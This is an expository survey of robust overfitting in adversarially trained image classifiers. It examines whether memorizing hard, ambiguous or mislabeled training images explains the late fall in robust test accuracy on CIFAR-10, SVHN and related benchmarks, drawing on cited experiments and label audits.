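# Memorization of hard and mislabeled examples as a cause of robust overfitting

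## What are robust overfitting and memorization?

Robust overfitting is a fall in an image classifier's accuracy on attacked test images late in adversarial training, while its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Adversarial training is the usual defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. The network trains on images perturbed to fool it instead of on clean ones. Researchers have proposed several causes for the late decline, including memorization. According to this explanation, the network has by that stage learned most of the general patterns in the data, and further training fits odd, ambiguous or wrongly labeled images one at a time, which makes the network less robust on images outside the training set.

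### Adversarial training and its attacks

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the task as two nested problems, which for a training set of $n$ images come to:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. The loss $L$ is usually cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to $y_i$. The perturbation $\delta_i$ must lie in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, which in most experiments contains every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon$ is often 8/255, or 8 steps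 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. This version is called PGD-AT.

PGD, projected gradient descent, is the method that approximates the inner problem. For a single image $x$ with label $y$, it starts from a random point near the image and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

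The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign. The step size $\alpha$ is typically 2/255. The projection $\Pi$ then moves the result back inside the budget. PGD-10 means ten such steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

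TRADES is the other common training method. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds: clean images it already gets wrong, and images it gets right that sit within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\left\{L(f(X),Y) + \max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} L(f(X),f(X'))/\lambda\right\}$$

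Here $f(X)$ is the network's output on the clean image $X$, $Y$ is the label, and $X'$ ranges over the images within $\epsilon$ of $X$. Later papers write $\beta$ for the weight $1/\lambda$ and measure the second term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The label appears only in the first term, so TRADES pushes the output on the perturbed image toward the network's own prediction on the clean image, whereas PGD-AT pushes it toward the label. This difference matters for explanations that attribute robust overfitting to labels. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, increasing $1/\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

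PGD is also the usual way to test a trained network, but it can overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. On one CIFAR-10 defense, dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack work again.

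Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but two of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. So a method that seems to reduce robust overfitting when tested with PGD, but not with AutoAttack, may not reduce it at all.

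### The late decline in robust accuracy

Deep learning practitioners normally train for as long as they can, because longer training rarely hurts test performance. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that long adversarial training does hurt robust test accuracy. The paper's CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training set), and the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped just after the first drop, peaked at 56.8%, then fell to 48.6% by the end. The same decline occurred on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on the much larger ImageNet.

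| Dataset | Budget ε | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap | Gap under an ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 31.8 |

The last column is for attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. Some caution is needed with the ImageNet rows because Rice and colleagues got them by continuing to train robust networks that others had released, and the final accuracies vary a lot from epoch to epoch.

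Robust overfitting seems to depend on a low learning rate and does not require a sudden drop in it. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy starts to decline shortly after the first learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules, the accuracy curves were smoother but peaked lower and still declined. On SVHN, the learning rate started at 0.01, a tenth of the CIFAR value, and robust accuracy began to fall before the learning rate had decayed.

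Keeping the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network partway through training) recovered most of the gains that newer methods had reported. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, early-stopped PGD-AT reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. TRADES fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence.

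They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network. Stopping training early, based on results on 1,000 held-out images, gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Penalties on large weights ended at 47.0% or lower, cutout (masking a patch of each image) at 51.2%, and mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) at 50.9%. Adding images with machine-made labels and stopping early reached 59.8%, the only combination that clearly beat early stopping alone. Wider networks did better overall but still lost robustness late in training.

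Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Their results are a useful baseline for what follows. From the best checkpoint to the final one, accuracy under PGD-10 fell 7.72 points, from 52.64% to 44.92%. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell 5.90 points, from 47.74% to 41.84%, so the decline is not an artifact of a weak test. Meanwhile, clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, rose from 83.75% to 84.82%. Clean accuracy often rises while robustness falls, but not always. In the ImageNet run at 4/255, Rice and colleagues saw clean accuracy drop by 13.5 points too.

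Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, a failure of training with one-step attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, the network adapts to the weak attack used in training, and a stronger attack fools it even on the training images. Robust overfitting appears only on test images, and it occurs even under the same attack used in training.

### Two meanings of memorization

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found a range of inconsistent definitions of "memorization" and criticized many papers for using the word as a synonym for "fitting" or "learning". Two of its meanings matter for robust overfitting.

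The older one is the ability to fit labels that contain no pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained ordinary networks without adversarial attacks. An Inception network reached 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy, which is about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, with over a million images and a thousand classes, training accuracy on random labels was 95.20%. The training recipe needed no changes, and weight penalties did not reliably prevent the fit. Since nothing connects a random label to its image, the network can only learn the label by storing it. Yet the same architecture, trained on true CIFAR-10 labels without explicit regularization, reached 85.75% test accuracy. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the resulting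 puzzle as a learning algorithm that generalizes well even though the class of functions it can produce is not simple.

Random labels show that a network *can* memorize, and leave open which images it memorizes in a normal dataset. For that, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for each training example:

$$m_i = P\big(h_{\text{with}}(x_i)=y_i\big) - P\big(h_{\text{without}}(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

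Here $h_{\text{with}}$ is a classifier trained on the whole training set, and $h_{\text{without}}$ is a classifier trained by the same algorithm on the set without example $i$. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. If 95% of networks trained with a picture classify it correctly, but only 10% of networks trained without it do, its score is 0.85, and the networks trained with it have memorized its label. A typical picture of a ship scores near 0, because networks can learn to classify it from the other pictures of ships.

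Computing the formula directly requires retraining for every image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and comparing, for each image, the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

Feldman also showed that the average memorization score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. The same arithmetic should hold with "correct under attack" in place of "correct". If so, robust overfitting involves some memorization almost by definition, because the gap between robust training and robust test accuracy widens. The causal claim, that memorizing particular images lowers robust test accuracy, still needs evidence. A gap can widen while test accuracy stays flat or improves, as often happens in standard training.

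### Why ordinary training tolerates it

Feldman explains that tolerance by noting that classes are mixtures of many subpopulations, most of them rare. The bird class, for example, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A training set of $n$ images will contain some subpopulations exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up roughly $1/n$ of all data, memorizing its single example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation and lowers the overall error by on the order of $1/n$. If it is far rarer, memorizing gains nothing. A learner that sees only one example cannot tell which case applies, so its best policy is to memorize the example either way.

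Feldman considered 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common has frequency proportional to $1/i$). About 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that does not fit them has an error roughly 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

Feldman and Zhang found signs of this in real networks. On CIFAR-100, they identified 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image strongly influenced a particular test image. Deleting the training images in those pairs cut accuracy on the influenced test images from 72.14% to 45.38%, and overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Some of the strongest pairs are near-duplicate photographs, a by-product of how people collected the dataset, but most only look similar.

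Feldman's argument applies less well to wrong labels. In his model, memorizing a mislabeled example helps only when the example is one of a kind and its label is still the best available guess. When many similar images are labeled correctly, memorizing the wrong label can do harm. The harm is small on standard benchmarks because few of their labels are wrong. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues corrupted a growing share of CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds the same caveat about high noise rates and notes that the theory's settings may not carry over to more typical datasets. All of this concerns clean accuracy. Under attack, the network must fit every allowed perturbation of an atypical image as well as the image itself, and Feldman's argument doesn't guarantee that memorization is still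 worthwhile.

### Atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled images

A network has to memorize several kinds of images. Feldman and Zhang described those with memorization scores near 1 as "atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled". An atypical image has a correct label but an unusual appearance, like an ostrich filling the frame in a class made up mostly of small birds on branches. An ambiguous image could belong to more than one class, like a blurred thumbnail of a furry animal that would make a careful annotator hesitate between cat and dog. A mislabeled image clearly shows one class but has the label of another, like a truck labeled "ship".

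These examples call for different treatment. A truck labeled "ship" needs a new label, the blurred animal arguably needs a target that splits its probability between two classes, and the ostrich is the kind of example that Feldman argues for keeping. But they look much alike during training, and *SoK* (2023), an overview of memorization research, repeats Feldman's point that mislabeled samples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable at that stage. Adversarial training may add a further group of images whose correct label no longer fits after an attack perturbs them.

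### A version of the hypothesis that could fail

Papers on robust overfitting usually call an image "hard" if it has high loss or is often misclassified during training, and they seldom compute Feldman's score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attributed the decline to the network's fitting of hard perturbed images. They found that the hardest images in CIFAR-10 were diverse, some ambiguous and some mislabeled, while the easiest looked much alike. Dong and colleagues blamed one-hot labels, which give all probability to one class and so train the network toward full confidence even on images near a decision boundary. Most recently, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) stated in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training fits hard examples only by memorizing them,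 and that this lowers robustness.

Versions of the memorization explanation roughly agree that robust test accuracy falls because the network begins to fit hard training images, and that it would fall much less if those images were absent or had better targets. If so, the decline should begin when the network starts fitting hard images. CIFAR-10 alone is a poor test of this because so much changes at once when the learning rate drops. On SVHN, the decline comes before any learning rate decay, so the network would have to start fitting hard images early too. The images whose loss falls during the decline should be mainly the hard ones, and a network trained only on easy images should show little or no decline.

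Controlled interventions are the best test of the memorization hypothesis. If it is right, removing hard images should shrink the best-to-last gap more than removing the same number of random images, and correcting wrong labels should shrink it without removing anything. A smaller gap alone is weak evidence because many things can produce one. For example, cutout left a gap of only 2.1 points in experiments by Rice and colleagues, even though it masks patches of easy and hard images alike. If robust accuracy fell just as far on data with no hard or mislabeled images, the hypothesis would be wrong as a general account, even if it explained some of the overfitting on CIFAR-10.

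## Which training images are hard under adversarial training?

Hard images, defined as those with high loss or frequent errors during adversarial training, may be atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled. Estimating the share of each kind requires a way to rank the images and outside information about their labels.

### Measuring difficulty

Liu and colleagues rank images by their average loss over training. If training lasts $M$ epochs and $\theta_t$ denotes the network's parameters at epoch $t$, the average adversarial loss of an image $x$ with label $y$ is

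$$\bar{L}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} L(\theta_t,\ x'_t,\ y)$$

where $x'_t$ is the perturbed image that PGD finds against the network at epoch $t$. The difficulty of $x$ is its percentile within the training set:

$$d(x) = P\big(\bar{L}(x) > \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(\bar{L}(x) = \bar{L}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a uniformly random training image, and the second term splits ties evenly. A made-up training set of five images and four epochs shows the calculation:

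| Image | Loss at epochs 1 to 4 | Average loss | Difficulty | Epochs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ship | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Typical truck | 1.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Bird in foliage | 2.0, 1.4, 1.0, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Blurred cat | 2.4, 2.2, 1.8, 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Truck labeled "ship" | 3.0, 3.6, 3.2, 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3 |

The blurred cat has a higher average loss than three of the five images and ties only with itself, so its difficulty is 3/5 + 1/2 × 1/5 = 0.7. The average loss separates the mislabeled truck from the rest because the network took so long to fit it. The final losses would hardly separate it, since the network fits all five images by epoch 4.

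By this formula, the hardest images score near 1. Liu and colleagues print reversed values above their example images, with 0.9994 for an easy plane and 0.0004 for a hard one. They seem to have flipped the scale in their appendix too, where they report a correlation of +0.89 between difficulty and training weight for a method that gives hard images *less* weight. All values below follow the formula, so higher means harder.

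A percentile also doesn't show whether a dataset has many hard images or few, because a tenth of any large training set has a difficulty above 0.9, even if every label is correct and every image is clear.

Lee and colleagues mainly use the accumulated 0-1 loss, which counts how often the network misclassifies an image during training, as in the last column of the table. For the training method they built on this score, they counted errors on clean images up to epoch 90, ten epochs before the learning rate dropped. They therefore identified the hard images before robust overfitting normally sets in, whereas the average loss used by Liu and colleagues also includes later epochs, when robust overfitting occurs. The choice between loss and error count seems to matter little. Liu and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of about 0.95 for both a ResNet-18 and a larger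 WideResNet.

Two other scores come from research on standard training. EL2N is the average length of the error vector, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-y\rVert_2$, where $f(x)$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ is the one-hot label. It is 0 for a confident correct prediction, $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$ for a confident wrong one, and 0.95 for an even guess over ten classes. Lee and colleagues use it because it approximates the size of the loss gradient, which is roughly how much an image affects the updates to the network's parameters.

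An image's consistency score is the expected accuracy on that image of networks trained on subsets of the data that exclude it, so here a *low* score means a hard image. This is close to the second probability in Feldman's memorization score, so if networks always fit an image they train on, its memorization score is roughly one minus its consistency score. The consistency score is therefore the closest of these measures to memorization in Feldman's sense, but Lee and colleagues took their values from standard networks, and different images may be hard for adversarially trained ones.

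### Do networks agree on the hard images?

The same images tend to be hard for different networks, which suggests that hardness doesn't come mostly from the randomness of training. Dong and colleagues trained two networks with PGD-AT from different random seeds and ranked all training images by adversarial loss. The Kendall rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.85. This coefficient is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 92% of pairs were in the same order. For two different architectures, a WideResNet and a ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.78, which means 89% of pairs were in the same order.

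Liu and colleagues measured the average absolute difference in $d$ between two training runs, which would be about 1/3 for unrelated rankings (they give 0.375). The difference was 0.023 between a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs and one trained for 200, and at most 0.036 between the ResNet-18 and a WideResNet. These figures may be somewhat too low. In a second comparison in the same appendix, repeated runs of a ResNet-18 under PGD differ by 0.086, about five times as much as in the first, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. Even 0.086 is far below 1/3, so hardness still depends much more on the data than on the network or the length of training.

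Which images are hard also depends on the perturbation. An image's difficulty when clean and its difficulty under PGD differed by 0.17 on average, about half the difference expected by chance. Between clean images and images with altered contrast, the difference was 0.32, nearly the chance level. It is therefore safer to call an image hard under a given perturbation than hard in general, and a list of hard images from standard training is only a rough substitute for one from adversarial training.

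Dong and colleagues took the agreement between networks as support for their view that one-hot labels are unsuitable for some images. The support is weak, because an unusual bird with a suitable label would also be hard for every network. Some of the agreement may also come from differences in difficulty between classes. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images are spread very unevenly over the classes, and the five harder classes are birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. A PGD-AT network's robust accuracy was 36.0% on those five classes and 67.6% on the other five. If cats are generally harder than ships, two networks will order most cat–ship pairs the same way even if they rank the images within each class differently.

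Because of this unevenness, "the hardest 10,000 images" can also be different sets in different papers. Liu and colleagues took the 1,000 hardest from each class, while Lee and colleagues took the hardest overall. Lee and colleagues argue that balancing the classes distorts the results because adversarial training is much less effective on some classes than on others.

### How many hard images have wrong labels?

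Researchers who look at the hardest images often see bad labels, but audits of the labels suggest that this description doesn't fit the hard group as a whole. Dong and colleagues describe their hardest images as difficult to recognize and possibly mislabeled. They don't claim that the dataset's own labels are wrong, but object to using one-hot targets for perturbed images. Liu and colleagues based a similar description on a display of planes from CIFAR-10 and zeros from SVHN. Such displays contain only a handful of images from the extreme end of the ranking.

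Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels and showed each flagged image to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. By this standard, 54 of the 275 flagged images in the CIFAR-10 test set were mislabeled, or 0.54% of the whole set. In CIFAR-100, 585 of 2,235 were mislabeled, or 5.85% of the whole set. These rates miss any errors among the unflagged images, which nobody checked. They also count many ambiguous images as errors. A majority of workers chose the algorithm's alternative label for only 18 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, and there was no majority for 32.

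CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes for each CIFAR-10 test image, avoids the problem of unflagged errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) found that the most common vote differs from the official label for 0.8% of images. The ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues audited do not include SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The 0.15% label error rate they found for MNIST is weak evidence about SVHN, because MNIST digits are handwritten.

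How much of the hard group could these errors fill? Guo uses a simple identity for this kind of question:

$$\text{share of the group with wrong labels} = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, $f$ is the size of the hard group as a share of the dataset, and $c$ is the share of all mislabeled images that end up in the group. Papers on robust overfitting often treat the hardest 10% or 20% of images as the hard group. Setting $c=1$, so that every mislabeled image lands there, gives the largest possible share. If the 50,000 training labels are as accurate as the test labels, the numbers come out as follows:

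| Dataset and audit | Wrong labels (π) | Wrong training labels | Largest share of hardest 10% | Largest share of hardest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues | 0.54% | 270 | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Guo | 0.8% | 400 | 8% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, Northcutt and colleagues | 5.85% | 2,925 | 58.5% | 29.3% |

On CIFAR-10, at least nine in ten of the hardest 5,000 images probably have an acceptable label. Mislabeled images could make up half of that group only if at least 5% of the training set were mislabeled, which is more than six times the higher of the two measured rates. On CIFAR-100, mislabeled images could make up more than half of the hardest tenth, though the audit doesn't show that they do.

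Guo's main result may explain why the galleries show so many wrong labels. Guo selected images that standard classifiers fail on and found that the stricter the selection, the larger the share of wrong labels. A recent relabeling puts ImageNet's overall label error rate at 11.1%, but the rate is 28% among images that a single ResNet-50 misclassifies and 61% among those that a group of 66 supervised classifiers all get wrong. On CIFAR-10, the strictest selections left only 13 to 36 images, and about half of these were mislabeled. The dozen hardest images may well be mostly label errors, even if errors are rare among the hardest 5,000. None of these classifiers was adversarially trained. Adversarially trained networks misclassify many more correctly labeled images, so wrong labels should make up a smaller share of their failures.

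Ambiguity could account for more of the hard group. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) labeled each image with the answer of one randomly chosen CIFAR-10H annotator and found that 5.1% of the labels were wrong. If that is close to the average rate of dissent, at most about a fifth of the images can have a quarter or more of their annotators dissenting. The true share is surely lower, because some of the dissent falls on clear images. Ambiguous images could therefore outnumber mislabeled ones several times over, but this doesn't establish that they are the images networks find hard under attack.

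CIFAR-10N provides a second set of human labels for the training images, with three crowd workers labeling each image, as *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) describes. The first worker's label differs from the original for 17.2% of images, the majority vote differs for 9.0%, and at least one of the three labels differs for 40.2%. These much higher rates measure the new workers' errors against the original labels, not errors in the original labels. Most of the workers' errors probably reflect carelessness. If each worker erred independently on 17.2% of images, about 43% of images would have at least one wrong label, which is close to the actual 40.2%. If the errors were concentrated on a limited number of confusing images, the figure would be much lower.

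### Growth of difficulty with the perturbation budget

If most hard CIFAR-10 images have acceptable labels, the attack must make many of them hard. Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon$ = 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and measured the average EL2N score of the 10,000 easiest and 10,000 hardest images after the learning rate had dropped. The easy images had similarly small errors at every $\epsilon$, while the error on the hard images rose markedly as $\epsilon$ grew. In the 8/255 network, the gap between clean and perturbed versions of an image was also wider for hard images than for easy ones.

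They explain the pattern with a linear classifier for two classes. Suppose an image lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, at distance $d$, and the classifier gives the right class a probability of $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$. An attack of size $\epsilon$ moves the image $\epsilon$ closer to the boundary, so the error, meaning the probability given to the wrong class, rises from $1-\sigma(d)$ to $1-\sigma(d-\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon=1$, the error rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for an image at distance 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for an image at distance 4. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for the size of the loss gradient. The gap between a hard and an easy image widens under attack as long as $\epsilon$ is smaller than the average of their two distances.

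The experiment is less controlled than the model because it uses a different network for each budget. Standard training fits hard images far more easily than adversarial training does, so part of the rise in error from $\epsilon=0$ to 8/255 reflects how much of the hard group each network had fit when Lee and colleagues measured the error.

The linear model suggests that, among hard images, the attack raises error most on correctly labeled ones near the boundary. A clearly mislabeled image is already on the wrong side of the boundary, so its error has less room to grow. At a distance of 2 on that side, the same attack raises the error only from 0.88 to 0.95.

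## Does robust accuracy fall when the network starts to fit hard images?

On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy starts to fall at about the time the network starts to fit hard training images. Both changes follow the first drop in the learning rate, so the timing alone doesn't show that one causes the other. More direct evidence comes from networks trained on only easy or only hard images, and from experiments that leave hard images out of training.

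### Training curves for easy and hard images

Liu and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set into ten equal groups by difficulty under PGD. They trained a ResNet-18 on the whole set for 200 epochs, divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150, and plotted the average loss of four of the groups. Early on, loss fell much faster in the easiest tenth than in the other three groups. Late in training, loss fell fastest in the hardest tenth and in the group between the 60th and 70th percentiles of difficulty, while robust test error rose.

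They also measured the length of the activation vector in the last layer before the output, which they treat as a sign of how strongly the network extracts robust features. Easy images had much longer vectors than hard images early in training, but hard images caught up late in training. This may reflect the same change, since longer vectors generally go with more confident predictions.

Lee and colleagues found the same timing in a larger network, a WideResNet. At epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images didn't change. In a network trained on clean images, test accuracy fell only marginally after the same learning rate drop. Larger perturbation budgets produced a steeper rise on the hard training images and a steeper fall on the test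 set.

Some of this pattern follows from how difficulty is defined. Liu and colleagues rank images by average loss over the whole run, so an image that the network fits early counts as easy almost by definition. By epoch 100 the easy images have little loss left, so any large fall in loss after that has to be on harder images, whatever the network learns. The comparison across budgets has a similar problem, because a larger budget leaves more of the hard images unfitted before the drop, and accuracy on them has more room to rise afterwards.

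The loss curves show that the network starts to fit many images late in training, not just a few strange ones. If the groups between the 70th and 90th percentiles behaved like their neighbors, the network started to fit about 40% of the training set, or 20,000 images. The label audits suggest that only 270 to 400 CIFAR-10 training labels are wrong, so mislabeled images can be only a small part of what the network fits during the decline.

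### The learning rate as a common cause

The learning-rate drop could explain when robust overfitting starts, even if hard images play no part. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a drop. Robust overfitting appeared only in the networks trained with one. It began immediately after the drop, whichever epoch they chose, and larger drops (up to twentyfold) made it worse. Rice and colleagues still saw robust overfitting when they moved the first drop from epoch 100 to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90.

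Wang and colleagues also checked how dropping the learning rate affects fitting. They collected perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and, from epoch 150 onward, tested the network on them again. It classified most of them correctly if the learning rate had dropped, but fewer than 25% if the rate had stayed high.

So a low learning rate lets the network fit images it previously couldn't, as the memorization hypothesis requires. But it could also do harm in another way, such as by making the decision boundary more intricate around images the network had already fitted. Wang and colleagues blame memorization, but in their account the network memorizes misleading features that the attack adds to images, and the images needn't be unusual.

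A low learning rate can be enough to make robust accuracy fall, even if the rate never drops during training. One of the released ImageNet models gradually lost robust accuracy while Rice and colleagues trained it at a constant rate, apparently 0.001. A second model, trained under an ℓ2 budget, changed little until they lowered its rate to 0.001. Curves for easy and hard images on SVHN, where the decline starts before the learning rate decays, could separate the two explanations. The curves from Liu and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues are for CIFAR-10, where both explanations predict the same thing.

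Wang and colleagues varied the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ from 0 to 20/255 and found that robust overfitting grew until about 10/255, then shrank. Liu and colleagues point out that when the budget is too large for training to converge, the network gives the same answer for every image, and robust accuracy doesn't decline late in training. This is consistent with the memorization hypothesis, since a network that can't fit hard images can't be harmed by fitting them, but it is equally consistent with any other explanation in which the network must first fit its training data.

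The best control for the learning rate comes from an experiment in the appendix of Lee and colleagues. They ran PGD-AT on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 chosen at random from the rest. After the learning rate dropped, they continued training on all 20,000 images, only the hard ones, or only the random ones. Robust test accuracy fell in the two runs that kept the hard images and rose in the run without them. All three runs had the same learning rate drop, and the hard-only and random-only runs used equal amounts of data, so neither the drop nor the amount of data explains why those two runs differed.

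This experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the hardest 10,000 images made up half of the data instead of the usual fifth. A smaller version used 5,000 hard images, 5,000 random images and a budget of about 4/255. In that version, dropping the hard images at epoch 100 also improved the test accuracy of networks trained on clean images, though by less. This suggests that hard images at such high concentrations do some harm even without an attack.

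### Training on only easy, random or hard images

If fitting hard images causes robust accuracy to fall, a network trained without them should not show the decline. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000, with equal numbers from each class. Under PGD-AT, the network trained on random images lost robust accuracy late in training, as usual, but the one trained on easy images did not. The one trained on hard images stayed near chance on the test set, and training longer or changing the optimizer and learning rate did not help. The pattern was the same on SVHN with subsets of 20,000 images. On CIFAR-10, smaller perturbation budgets produced milder declines.

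Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, got a similar result with much larger subsets. They scored each CIFAR-10 image by the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack, then split every class into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half. Adversarial training on the high-scoring half gave high robustness and almost no robust overfitting, while the low-scoring half gave much lower robustness and much more overfitting. In standard training, however, the low-scoring half gave better clean accuracy.

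The lack of a decline on easy images is surprising because smaller training sets normally make overfitting worse. But easy images look much alike, and the network may have fitted nearly all of them before the learning rate dropped, leaving little to learn afterwards. If so, the decline requires some images that the network hasn't yet fitted, but they needn't be of a special, harmful kind.

Avoiding the decline also didn't make the network more robust overall. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on the 10,000 easiest images reached 39.56% robust accuracy, while one trained on all 50,000 images still had 46.07% at the end of training, after overfitting. The two runs also differed in length, so the choice of images may not explain the whole gap.

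The hard-only networks show something different from robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues describe them as overfitting more severely, but their robust test accuracy never gets far above chance, so there is little for them to lose late in training. They fail to generalize from the start. Lee and colleagues measured how this failure depends on the budget, using a strong attack called Adaptive Auto Attack:

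| Training budget ε | Clean accuracy, easy 10,000 | Clean accuracy, hard 10,000 | Robust accuracy, easy 10,000 | Robust accuracy, hard 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 78.46% | 77.60% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 75.66% | 45.47% | 62.00% | 22.54% |
| 4/255 | 69.65% | 32.17% | 51.51% | 9.04% |
| 8/255 | 61.63% | 19.92% | 39.56% | 8.68% |

Without an attack, a network trained only on hard images does almost as well as one trained only on easy images. This suggests that hard images contain plenty of information about their classes, and that most of them probably don't have wrong labels. Under attack, the network seems able to use little of that information. At 8/255, it scores below the 10% that a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

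The uneven mix of classes in this hard subset probably doesn't explain the near-chance results, since Liu and colleagues also got them from a balanced hard subset.

Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison with clean training and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. In both cases, networks trained on the hardest images scored well above chance on the test set, and none of the subsets produced severe overfitting. They conclude that the harm appears only in training against strong perturbations. The clean result supports this, although they ranked images separately for each kind of training, so the "hard" images in the clean runs partly differ from those in the PGD runs.

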